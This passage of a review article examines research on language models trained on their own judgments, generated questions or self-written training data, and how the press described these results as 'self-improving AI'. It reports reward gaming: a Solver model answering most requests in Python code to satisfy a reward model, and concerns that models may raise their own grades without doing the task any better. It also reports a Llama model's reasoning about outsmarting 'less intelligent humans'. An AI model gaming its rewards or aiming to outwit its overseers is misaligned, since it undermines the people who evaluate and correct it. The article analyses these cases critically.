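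| New prompts for each round | Llama 2-Chat 70B, a separate model whose weights stayed fixed |
| Decision on when to stop training | Claude 2 compared successive versions on 253 prompts |
| Most of the final grades | GPT-4 |

The judging examples mattered most. Without them, the model often failed to grade in the required format, and most of its grades were 4. Two rounds then produced only 541 and 429 usable pairs, and the resulting models performed much worse than M2 and M3.

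The prompts were probably replaceable, since M1, M2 and M3 could each write new ones in all 30 trials. The researchers used Llama 2-Chat to save time. Within each round, the model's own grades selected among answers, but Claude 2, an outside model, chose which version of the model to keep. GPT-4's grading affected only the measurement, but a grader that favors long answers as much as the trained judge does will reward the same fault. Yuan and colleagues raised this possibility and called for a deeper analysis.

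They also described the results as preliminary. They had run three iterations in a single setting, and only two of those trained on the model's own grades, since the first was the initial fine-tuning that produced M1. They had not tested the models for safety or worked out when a model might learn to get higher grades from itself without writing better answers. They expected the improvement to level off in realistic settings.

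### Did the judge get better too?

A reward model trained on human preferences normally stays fixed while the chatbot learns from it. Yuan and colleagues instead used the same weights to write answers and grade them. Their most ambitious claim was that training the model to give better answers might also make it a better grader, which would improve the next round's training data. They called this "a kind of virtuous circle".

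The model's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% at M1 to 81.7% at M3, without any new judging examples. Two measures of rank correlation also rose. The researchers suggested that as a model gets better at following instructions, it also gets better at following grading instructions.

The increase is small, however. The test's 541 answers make very roughly 500 pairs, so three points is about 15 pairs. Before the loop began, adding the 1,630 human-filtered judging examples had raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, more than four times the gain from both rounds of self-training. The test also used answers written by people, whereas the loop depends on the model grading its own answers.

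### Training the judge as well

In July 2024 another team from Meta, Berkeley and New York University tried to improve the judge deliberately. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that the earlier method's gains levelled off quickly because it did not train the model to judge. In the new method, after writing and grading answers, the model also compares pairs of its own gradings and picks the one it judges more accurate.

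The team started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained as a chatbot, and fine-tuned it on the earlier judging examples. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer 11 times. For each prompt, a script chose the answer whose grades varied most to train the model as a judge. The model compared the gradings of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and the best and worst gradings became a preference pair. The team then used DPO to train the model on both pairs of answers and pairs of gradings.

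The team also changed how the loop chose pairs of answers. It now preferred the shortest of the answers scoring close to the top score and rejected the longest of those scoring close to the lowest. They gave the original self-rewarding method the same length control, so the comparison is also a useful second test of that method. These are the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
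|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 25.47% | 26.93% | 30.38% | 34.87% | 35.49% |
| Meta-Rewarding | 25.47% | 27.85% | 32.66% | 35.45% | 39.44% |

The self-rewarding model gained 10 points while its answers stayed at around 2,000 characters, so longer answers can't explain all of the method's effect, at least with GPT-4 as grader. But nearly all of the gain came in the first three rounds. In the fourth round, the score on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests, fell from 28.2% to 27.3%.

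Meta-Rewarding did better than self-rewarding, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training the judge. The two methods were less than a point apart after round 3. Nearly all of Meta-Rewarding's lead appeared in round 4, when the judge was no longer being trained, and that round also used a stronger length-control setting. On Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding's best score of 29.1% was less than a point above the best self-rewarding score, and each score had a margin of error of about two points. By round 4, the two judges agreed with GPT-4 about equally often on the models' own choices of best and worst answers (79.3% and 78.4%, excluding ties).

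The team stopped training the judge after two rounds because the part of the model that compared gradings had become biased toward higher scores and toward whichever grading came first. When two gradings gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round. When the scores were the same, its preference for the first grading rose from 48% to 88%. The judge learned from these choices, and its average grade climbed from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. Its agreement with human rankings improved early on, but the gain did not last.

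Adding a judge of the judge therefore didn't solve the problem, because the new judge had its own biases and nothing outside the model corrected them. An outside judge would not necessarily have done better. The team also tried Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model more than four times the model's size, and it gave a lower win rate after one round (24.63% against 27.85%). They suspected that it also favoured longer answers.

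### Judging one step at a time

Self-rewarding had improved models least at mathematics. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* that a single score for a long solution is too crude. In their test, GPT-4o's agreement with human evaluation was only 0.32 when it scored whole solutions, but 0.88 when it compared two candidates for the next step.

The method therefore has the model judge individual steps of a solution. At each point, the model writes six possible next steps and compares them in pairs. The steps with the most and the fewest wins form a preference pair, and the solution continues from the winner. If every candidate wins equally often, the program drops the previous step and tries again.

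The experiment consisted of three rounds on two Qwen2.5-Math models, which the Chinese company Alibaba had built for mathematics. The 7-billion-weight model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 55.7%, and the 72-billion-weight model's rose from 55.9% to 60.6%. Under ordinary self-rewarding, the smaller model's average rose from 51.9% to 53.1%, while the larger model's fell from 57.1% to 55.8%.

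Judging steps seems to work better than judging whole solutions, but the average gains are less reliable than they look. Two of the six benchmarks are small competitions, AIME with 30 problems and AMC with 40. After training, the larger model solved three more AIME problems and five more AMC problems, and those eight problems account for about four fifths of its average gain. On MATH, a much larger set, it improved by one point. The smaller model's gain of 3.8 points on MATH is more convincing.

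The virtuous circle did not appear here, since the judge's accuracy on 500 test comparisons barely changed. It went from 92.8% to 92.2% for the smaller model and stayed at 95.6% for the larger one. The judge had reached that level through the start-up training, before any self-rewarding. OpenAI's o1 wrote the judging examples for that training, and a reward model trained on PRM800K, a collection of solution steps marked by people, helped filter them. Another 28,889 worked solutions, which o1 had divided into steps, taught the models the step-by-step format. For the smaller model, the start-up training raised the average score by 15 points, more than three times as much as the self-rewarding rounds that followed.

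### Do models favour their own answers?

A model that judges its own outputs may favour them over those of other models, a tendency researchers call self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists it alongside other known biases, such as favouring an answer because of its position or length.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check the answers. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven others. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, and most of their self-preference was justified. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, when only one of the two solutions was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose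 its own, it was right 97% of the time.

When the same model's solution was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. It seldom got a problem wrong that a rival got right, but these are the cases in which the model could learn something from a judge. Writing out long reasoning before the verdict reduced the error.

Some of this apparent self-preference may have little to do with authorship. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution. They repeated four earlier studies with a control. Where a judge had compared its own inferior answer with a better one, they replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge still chose the inferior answer just as often, it was not favouring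 itself.

On AlpacaEval requests, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers 39.1% of the vote on average, but this was only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. The difference disappeared for some small models. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) offers an explanation for some of the remaining bias. Judges gave too much credit to text they found easy to predict, whether or not they had written it, and a model's own text is usually easy for it to predict.

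In a self-rewarding loop, all the candidate answers come from the same model, so a general preference for its own work gives none of them an advantage. The preference for predictable text is more of a concern, because it would make the model reward the answers it was already most likely to give, and training would make those answers more likely still. Even with a fair judge, a mistake that appears in all four candidates would survive.

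In the final AlpacaEval grading, by contrast, the grader is based on GPT-4 Turbo and compares M3's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, so any self-preference would probably have counted against M3. The effect also seems fairly small. When Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each grade the same five models, all three produced the same ranking. Mistral Large gave itself a higher score than the other two gave it, but still ranked itself third.

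### SPIN: a loop without a judge

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) avoided the judging problem. Its method, SPIN, needs a set of prompts paired with good answers. The model writes its own answer to each prompt, and the supplied answer is always treated as the better one. The model is then trained on these pairs with essentially the DPO loss, and the updated model writes new answers for the next round.

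In one example, a user asked how most people in Southampton commute. The model's first answer gave exact percentages, which it had apparently made up. The target answer included a disclaimer about having no current data and a general description of buses, trains and taxis. After one round, the model's answer included a similar disclaimer and left out the percentages.

The mathematics shows where this leads. In the ideal case, each answer's probability in the next round is proportional to

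current probability × (target probability / current probability)^(1/λ),

where λ plays the role of β. With λ = 1 the model would match the target answers in a single round, and with λ = 2 it would go halfway on a logarithmic scale. Once the model writes exactly as the target data does, the fraction is 1 for every answer and training changes nothing. Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed target "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the model.

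SPIN started from a version of Mistral 7B that had already been fine-tuned on the dataset that supplied the target answers. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 58.14 before SPIN and 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16 after each of four rounds. Another pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset lowered the score to 57.23, so comparing the target answers with the model's own improved the model more than imitation alone. A model trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs graded by GPT-4 scored 61.31, which SPIN passed in its second round.

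The gains shrank from 2.66 points to 0.19. This is expected when a model approaches its target, but some of the levelling-off may reflect the researchers' settings. They cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised β from 0.1 to 5 for the final one, and both changes make updates smaller.

SPIN's target answers came from UltraChat, a collection of about 1.4 million dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, although Chen, Deng and colleagues describe the answers as human data. SPIN was therefore training a 7-billion-parameter model to match a stronger chatbot, which is closer to distillation than to self-improvement.

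## What happened when models wrote their own questions and training data?

The self-rewarding loops and SPIN still used prompts, good answers or example judgments from outside the model. In 2025 several groups removed more of these inputs. TTRL and Intuitor used questions written by people, but without the answers. In Absolute Zero, R-Zero and Language Self-Play, the model wrote the questions too, and in SEAL it wrote the text for its own fine-tuning.

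Most of these systems use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a similar algorithm. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If every answer earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question, so a system that writes its own questions has to avoid ones that are too easy or too hard.

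### TTRL: practising on the test questions

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, used the majority vote to set the reward. The model writes 64 answers to a question, and a script treats the most frequent final answer as correct. The model then trains on 32 of the 64, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the vote and 0 for the rest. TTRL repeats the vote as the model changes, unlike the 2022 experiment with PaLM, which used a single vote before fine-tuning.

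The best-known result came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on the questions from each benchmark, for 80 episodes in the case of AIME, and then scored it on those same questions. The training did not include the correct answers. People normally read a benchmark score as an estimate of how a model would do on new questions, but these scores don't estimate that.

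Training on the test questions makes sense for someone who wants the best possible answers to a fixed batch of unsolved problems. The fair comparison is then with a vote among the original model's answers to the same problems, and TTRL did better. Single answers from the trained 7B model were right more often than a vote over 64 answers from the original. With a 1.5-billion-weight model on AMC, single answers after training scored more than 20 points above the original model's vote. When Zuo and colleagues trained the 7B model on one benchmark, its scores rose on others too. The gains therefore didn't come only from having seen particular questions, though the benchmarks are largely competition mathematics.

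Training on MATH-500 with the real answers gave scores only slightly better than TTRL's, even though the majority vote TTRL uses as its label is often wrong. On AIME, the vote was correct for only 37% of the problems at the start of training, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this effect a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the wrong label and still got the correct reward of 0. For example, if the right answer is 5 and the vote gives 8, an answer of 3 gets a reward of 0, just as it would with the right label.

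The 92% figure makes the rewards look better than they are. When the majority answer is wrong, as in the water-tank example, training rewards only wrong answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can then gain votes from round to round. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this problem from bad luck in sampling, where a small sample happens to favour an answer other than the model's most probable one. Drawing more samples reduces the bad luck, but it doesn't help when the most probable answer is wrong.

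Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the 1.5B model answered 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 questions correctly, but 36.3% of the medium ones. Its answers to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training on those questions, its answers averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. A model that does worse on easy questions than on medium ones is probably losing marks for reasons other than weak mathematics, such as reaching the token limit before it finishes. Accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest questions and 17 on the hardest. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method fails when the model starts with too little knowledge of the task.

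### Intuitor: confidence as the reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, did without the vote as well. Their method, Intuitor, rewards an answer according to how confident the model was while writing it. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The measure, called self-certainty, is

−(1/V) Σ log(V × pⱼ),

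where V is the size of the vocabulary, pⱼ is the probability of token j, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An answer's reward is the average over all its tokens.

In a hypothetical vocabulary of four tokens, the measure is 0 if all four are equally likely. It is about 0.43 if one token has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and about 2.1 if one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The formula does not include whether the answer is correct. The method relies on earlier research which found that models tend to be less confident when they lack the knowledge a question requires.

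The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from the MATH benchmark, with seven solutions to each problem. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with the answer key and, separately, with a vote, as in TTRL. The last two columns are coding tests, one on writing programs and the other on predicting a program's output.

| Reward | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | CRUXEval-O (%) |
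|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Intuitor scored 2 to 3 points lower on mathematics than training with the answer key, although the abstract reports that the two matched. It did better on code, despite having trained only on mathematics problems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it generalises better because it rewards the whole solution and not just the final answer. On mathematics, training with the vote did almost exactly as well as training with the answer key, which suggests that the correct answers added very little here.

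Results from a smaller model suggest why. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training and 71.1% after. Before training, it tended to produce repetitive text in the chat format that the test used. It probably could already do much of the arithmetic and learned to write a coherent answer, rather than learning arithmetic from its own confidence.

Intuitor still needed the 7,500 problems, which came from people, and a model that already knew a good deal of mathematics. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether rewarding average self-certainty, as Intuitor does, leads to sustained improvement, and proposes using the signal more selectively.

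### Absolute Zero: coding tasks checked by Python

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a different team had one model both set problems and solve them. Each problem is built from a program, an input and the output that the program returns. For example, a program might double every number in a list and add up the results, so that the input [1, 4] gives 10. The model trains on three types of task:

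- **Deduction** supplies the program and the input [1, 4] and asks for the output.
- **Abduction** supplies the program and the output 10 and asks for an input. An answer of [2, 3] is also correct, because Python checks only that the program returns 10.
- **Induction** supplies several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and asks for the program. Python then tests the model's program on further pairs that the model hasn't seen.

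To propose a deduction or abduction task, the model reads a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different program and an input for it. Python runs the program and rejects it if it crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the output goes into the answer key. The right answer is by definition whatever the program returns, so the model can set a problem without knowing the answer, and the answer key is very unlikely to be wrong. R-Zero and TTRL have no comparable guarantee that the answers they train on are correct.

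The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 0 if the solver fails every attempt at a task or succeeds at every attempt. Otherwise it earns 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate over several attempts. With eight attempts, a task that the solver gets right seven times earns the proposer 0.125, and one that it gets right only once earns 0.875. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver almost never solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as encouraging moderate difficulty. Both roles also lose points for badly formatted responses, and both sets of rewards update the same weights.

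#### What "zero data" means

"Zero data" refers to the reinforcement learning stage, in which the model saw no questions or answers written by people. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say the loop could have started without it. But the base models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, had already been trained on huge amounts of text and code. The strongest results came from versions that Alibaba had specialised for programming. People also chose the three task types, wrote the prompts, designed the rewards and used Python for every correctness check.

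#### What the model gained

Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score across coding and mathematics rose from 40.2 to 50.4 after training. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the training tasks involved code. Other models trained on human coding problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average.

According to its abstract, Absolute Zero outperformed models trained on tens of thousands of human examples. The best of these, Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on 57,000 mathematics problems and averaged 48.6, 1.8 points below Absolute Zero. But Open-Reasoner-Zero had started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, while Absolute Zero had started from the programming version. When Absolute Zero started from the ordinary version, it averaged 46.8. Absolute Zero did better among models that started from the programming version, where three trained on human data averaged between 41.5 and 44.3.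 Human problems were therefore not clearly better or worse than the model's own, and the choice of base model mattered about as much as the source of the problems.

Larger programming models gained more, with the 3B, 7B and 14B models improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B, which started at only 16.0, gained 3.2 points.

To test how much the model benefited from learning to set better problems, the researchers trained only the solver and left the proposer to write tasks from a prompt. The ordinary 7B model's score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 when both were trained, so about four fifths of the gain remained. Restricting the tasks to deduction reduced the final score further, to 43.3.

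#### The "uh-oh moment"

While training Llama 3.1 8B, Zhao and colleagues noticed several worrying passages in its reasoning. In one, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need human oversight, even if people no longer supply the tasks. They acknowledged that they had not worked out how to manage self-improving components safely.

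A strange sentence in a rationale is weak evidence that a model has such an aim, because language models can pick up talk of outsmarting humans from their pretraining text. The more general worry is easier to defend. The rewards depend on format and correct answers, so nothing in the training discourages such reasoning if the answer is right.

### R-Zero: questions that split the vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) removed the Python interpreter in *R-Zero*. Two copies of the same base model, the Challenger and the Solver, take turns training, with one fixed while the other trains. The Challenger trains by writing mathematics questions, and then the Solver trains on those questions.

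To score a question, the Solver answers it ten times. If p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2 × |p̂ − ½|.

The Challenger receives a reward of 1 for a question on which five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 if seven agree, and 0 if all ten agree. A second term reduces the reward for questions that resemble many others in the same batch, so that the Challenger doesn't keep repeating one successful question.

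p̂ measures how often the Solver's answers agree, which equals its accuracy only when the most common answer is correct. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe p̂ as the Solver's accuracy, and say they want questions that it gets right about half the time. A confusing question can divide the answers just as a difficult one can. To limit this problem, the researchers have the trained Challenger write 8,000 questions, and they keep only those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The Solver then trains on these questions, with the most common answer to each as the answer key.

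The *R-Zero* project page gives these average scores on mathematics benchmarks. In the second column, the Solver trained on questions from an untrained Challenger.

| Base model | Before | Untrained Challenger | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.58 | 44.36 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.18 | 51.87 | 53.39 | 53.84 | 54.69 |

The first round produced 5.5 points of the 4B model's 6.5-point gain, and 4.2 points of the 8B model's 5.5-point gain. The later rounds added little, and a fourth round made the 4B model worse. Training the Challenger seems to have mattered more than training the proposer in Absolute Zero, especially for the 4B model.

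The gains outside mathematics are less clear. On the project page, the 4B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rises from 37.38 to 51.53 after training. In the version published at a 2026 conference, it rises from 50.58 to 55.47. The base model's score was about 13 points higher in the published version and the trained model's was about 4 points higher, so the apparent gain fell from about 14 points to 5.

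R-Zero came closer than Absolute Zero to running on the model alone, since both the questions and the answer key came from copies of one model. People still supplied the prompts and the reward formula. They also chose mathematics, where a script can easily check whether two answers agree, and Qwen3 base models that were already fairly good at it. *Dr. Zero* (2026) later applied a similar method to models that answer questions by searching for information. It doesn't use human-written questions or answers either, but it relies on an outside search environment.

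### Language Self-Play: setting open-ended requests

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, tried the same idea on ordinary chatbot requests, which don't have outputs to check, as coding tasks do, or answers to count, as mathematics problems do. A single model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, was given a special prompt to write requests as the Challenger, and then answered them as the Solver.

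A separate reward model scores each answer. The Solver's reward is that score, and the Challenger's reward is the negative of the average score for answers to its request. The Challenger therefore learns to write requests that the Solver answers badly.

Requests can be hard to answer well for bad reasons, and in some runs the game degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not this helped. The team therefore added a second reward, in which a frozen copy of the original model gives both roles up to seven points per exchange for qualities such as a clear request and a useful answer. They found that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely".

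The Challenger generated more difficult requests over time. For example, a request after 500 steps was for an explanation of how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ. One after 1,000 steps was for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres with only a 12-litre scuba tank of air, and one after 1,500 was for a new programming language, including a compiler, in under 1,000 characters. The Solver's responses to the last two described the task as extremely challenging, "if not impossible", and then gave a design anyway.

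GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers to AlpacaEval requests with the original model's answers. Because ties count separately, the original model would win only a third of the time against itself. Language Self-Play won 40.6%, and ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of existing requests won 40.9%. Self-play after that ordinary training raised the win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%, a difference of about 18 of the benchmark's 805 requests. Without the quality reward, this additional self-play lowered the win rate slightly.

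"Data-free" in the title means that the researchers supplied no training requests. They did supply the reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on a large collection of preferences curated by people and AI. When they tried another reward model, rewards rose but AlpacaEval results did not improve. Kuba and colleagues say that the reward model's quality limits how good the trained model can become. The starting model had also been trained to follow instructions, using data that others had provided.

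### SEAL: writing its own training text

In the other systems, the model practised answering questions or requests, written by people or by the model itself. SEAL, an MIT system described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), instead trains a model to decide what it should train on when it is given new information. The model reads some material and writes a "self-edit", which can contain training text, training settings, or both. A program uses the self-edit to fine-tune the model, then tests the updated model. Self-edits that lead to better test results earn a reward, and the model learns to write more like them.

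The method puts one training loop inside another. The inner loop updates the model's knowledge, and the outer loop changes how it writes its own training material. The method uses ReST-EM, which fine-tunes the model on its successful outputs, because GRPO was unstable in this setting.

#### Learning facts from a passage

One experiment tested whether Qwen2.5-7B could learn a short passage from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and later answer questions about it without seeing the text. The model wrote a self-edit listing the passage's implications. If the passage was about a bridge that opened in 1932 after nine years of work, for instance, the model might add that construction began around 1923.

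In each of two rounds, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The researchers tested every self-edit, kept the best one for each passage, and trained the model on those 50. They then compared SEAL with simpler methods on new passages, either one at a time or 200 together. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
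|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own implications, before SEAL training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and its own implications, after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The paper's introduction reports a rise from 33.5% to 47.0%, but almost half of that gain came from just asking the model to write implications. Learning to write better implications added 7.3 points with single passages and 2.8 points with 200 passages together. The model's advantage over GPT-4.1 was about seven questions out of 974 with single passages, though it was larger with 200. GPT-4.1 had only received a prompt, whereas the smaller model had trained specifically on this task.

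The facts came from the passages, and the reward came from questions and answers that people had written about them. Zweiger and colleagues consider this use of outside data a strength, because methods that reward votes or confidence are limited by the model's own ability to evaluate. But it also prevents SEAL from training on text that has no questions attached. They suggest having the model write the questions while it can still see the passage.

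#### Choosing how to train on a puzzle

The other experiment used ARC puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Here the model made its self-edit by choosing from a menu which altered copies of the examples to train on, such as rotated or resized grids, along with the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and which tokens to learn from.

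Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct solved none of the ARC puzzles without fine-tuning. Before SEAL training, 20% of its self-edits led to a correct solution, and afterward 72.5% did. But the test had only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so successes rose from 8 to 29 out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles that this model could solve with the right training settings, and a configuration designed by people solved all eight. The experiment therefore shows that the model learned to choose good settings from a set of options, but it provides little evidence about the model's general ability to solve ARC puzzles.

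Of the six systems, SEAL comes closest to changing the learning method itself, because the model influences what it trains on and, in the puzzles, how it trains. However, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system, while in SEAL it can only supply data and settings to a fixed update procedure.

#### Cost and forgetting

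Most rewards are quick to calculate, because a script compares two answers or a model reads one. SEAL has to fine-tune and test a whole model to judge each self-edit, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. In the passage experiment, the researchers ran each test three times to reduce the effect of chance, so one round required 750 fine-tuning runs and took about six hours on two Nvidia H100 chips.

The main tests also started afresh for each update or batch of 200 passages. Zweiger and colleagues separately updated one model on a series of passages, retesting it on the earlier ones after each update, to see what would happen as the changes accumulated. Its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, though the model didn't collapse completely. SEAL's reward had not penalised it for losing what it had learned before.

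## Who called these results self-improving AI, and on what grounds?

Researchers called their models self-improving before the press did. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* is the title Huang and colleagues gave their 2022 paper on PaLM and majority voting. Its abstract describes a language model as "capable of self-improving with only unlabeled datasets", and compares the method to the way a person can reason better after thinking without outside input. Press reports that repeated the claim differ mainly in which of its limiting details they left out.

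### One round of training, reported as an ability

The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that language models "can improve themselves with their own answers". It also explained that the vote selects the most consistent answers, which "are not necessarily the correct ones", and gave the researchers' reason for thinking that wrong answers would do little harm.

The coverage put the gains at between 1.1 and 7.7 percent. These figures are percentage points and, like those in the abstract, they compare accuracy before and after training when the answer is chosen by majority vote among several samples. Accuracy on single answers improved by more, so in this respect the coverage understated the result.

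In *Google Publishes Technique for AI Language Model Self-Improvement*, an article for the software developer site InfoQ, Alford (2023) described a model fine-tuned on a dataset it had generated itself. Alford reported record accuracy on four of the six benchmarks, while the phrase in the paper's abstract was "state-of-the-art-level performance".

The Decoder did not mention that PaLM had gone through only one round. This omission is more serious than any rounding of the scores, because "improve themselves" suggests a process that keeps going. But the paper's own title gives the same impression.

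Readers on a forum for AI alignment researchers noticed the difference in meaning within about a week of the paper's first, anonymous release. One commenter thought "self-improvement" a reasonable name but only "vaguely related" to what AI safety writers had meant by it in the 2010s, an AI that could redesign its own architecture. The same commenter found it bizarre that the method worked, since it only narrows the range of answers a model gives, yet this brought the model closer to the truth.

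Another commenter found no mention of repeated rounds and asked whether the published scores came from one round or were the most that any number of rounds could achieve. This commenter also pointed to the experiment in which PaLM wrote its own practice questions. The gain there was smaller, but the commenter argued that this hardly matters if the process needs no people, because one can run it again. That argument works only if later rounds keep adding something, and the later rounds in the loop that Singh and colleagues ran the next year soon added little or nothing.

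Others in these discussions cared more about the consequences. One suggested that smaller companies without a private store of data, such as YouTube's videos, could now generate their own data. Another welcomed the method on safety grounds, because the model improves through reasoning in human language that people can read.

### A list of AI improving AI

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, kept a public list of cases in which AI systems had helped to improve AI systems. By October it had 39 entries. Woodside (2023), in *Examples of AI Improving AI*, defined the subject broadly, to include systems that improve themselves, other systems, or inputs such as chips. Woodside added that some writers had warned that "this 'recursive self-improvement,' if scaled up," could take AI beyond human control, and cited Nick Bostrom, Joseph Carlsmith and Dan Hendrycks.

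Of the ten most recent entries, two describe training a model on model-generated data, and only one of those, from DeepMind, describes doing so in a loop. Six involve better prompts, or answers that a model criticised, debugged or revised. As described, these would count as retrying, because they improve the output without changing the model. The remaining two use language models to help automate machine-learning experiments and to search for better network designs. They come closest to what the forum commenter meant by the older idea.

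Woodside's title is accurate, since every entry is a case of AI improving some part of AI. In the introduction, Woodside goes further and treats them all as early forms of recursive self-improvement. But finding a better prompt does not by itself make a program better at finding prompts. Woodside did hedge the warning by making the danger conditional on scale and by attributing the warning to others.

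### How the press covered the self-rewarding models

The Meta paper of January 2024 made a bolder claim than Huang and colleagues had, because it proposed that a model could improve at both writing and judging at the same time. The Decoder's *Meta's Self-Rewarding LLMs are designed to overcome the limitations of human feedback* reported that the model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an earlier GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. It questioned whether the score meant much in practice, because the grader was GPT-4, which favours longer answers and models trained on GPT-4's outputs. It also noted that the new model's answers grew longer with each round, and that the team had yet to check whether the model could learn to raise its reward without doing the task any better.

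These were good objections. The length correction that Dubois and colleagues published later that year bore out the one about long answers.

The Decoder's article covered the loop itself less well. It described training "without human input" and a model that could in theory keep improving because it was constantly evaluating its own answers. Yuan and colleagues had in fact used human-written answers and human rankings to start the loop. They had also written that the effect "likely saturates" in realistic settings, which the article did not mention.

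Wong (2024), in *Things Get Strange When AI Starts Training Itself*, covered a wave of this research for The Atlantic, including the self-rewarding paper, SPIN and ReST-EM. The headline is the most alarming of the group, and near the top of the article Wong imagines GPT-5 teaching GPT-6, and so on until the models surpass human intelligence. He then wrote that nobody was anywhere close to this. In most research, he reported, training one language model on another's feedback "stops working after a few cycles". The second version improves, but the third or fourth levels off or gets worse.

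Wong also noted, as many shorter reports did not, that the clearest successes had come in mathematics, code and games, where something outside the model can determine whether an answer is right. Rohan Taori, a computer scientist at Stanford, told him that in such cases the AI is learning less from another AI than from established criteria. Human feedback was still crucial for matters of taste, such as a pleasant tone.

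In the article, Stefano Soatto of Amazon Web Services compared self-training to buttering toast. Pretraining puts a pat of butter in the middle of the bread, and self-training spreads it, which makes the toast taste better but adds no butter. Soatto also said that models "cannot create one bit of information more than the data they're trained on". That is too strong, at least for loops with an outside check. When Python runs a program and rejects the model's answer, the model receives a fact that its weights may not have contained. Wong's example of chess programs that taught themselves moves that elite players struggle to understand is another such case, because the rules of chess decided every game. The toast comparison fits Meta's loop much better, because the grades came from the model itself.

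### The Strawberry report

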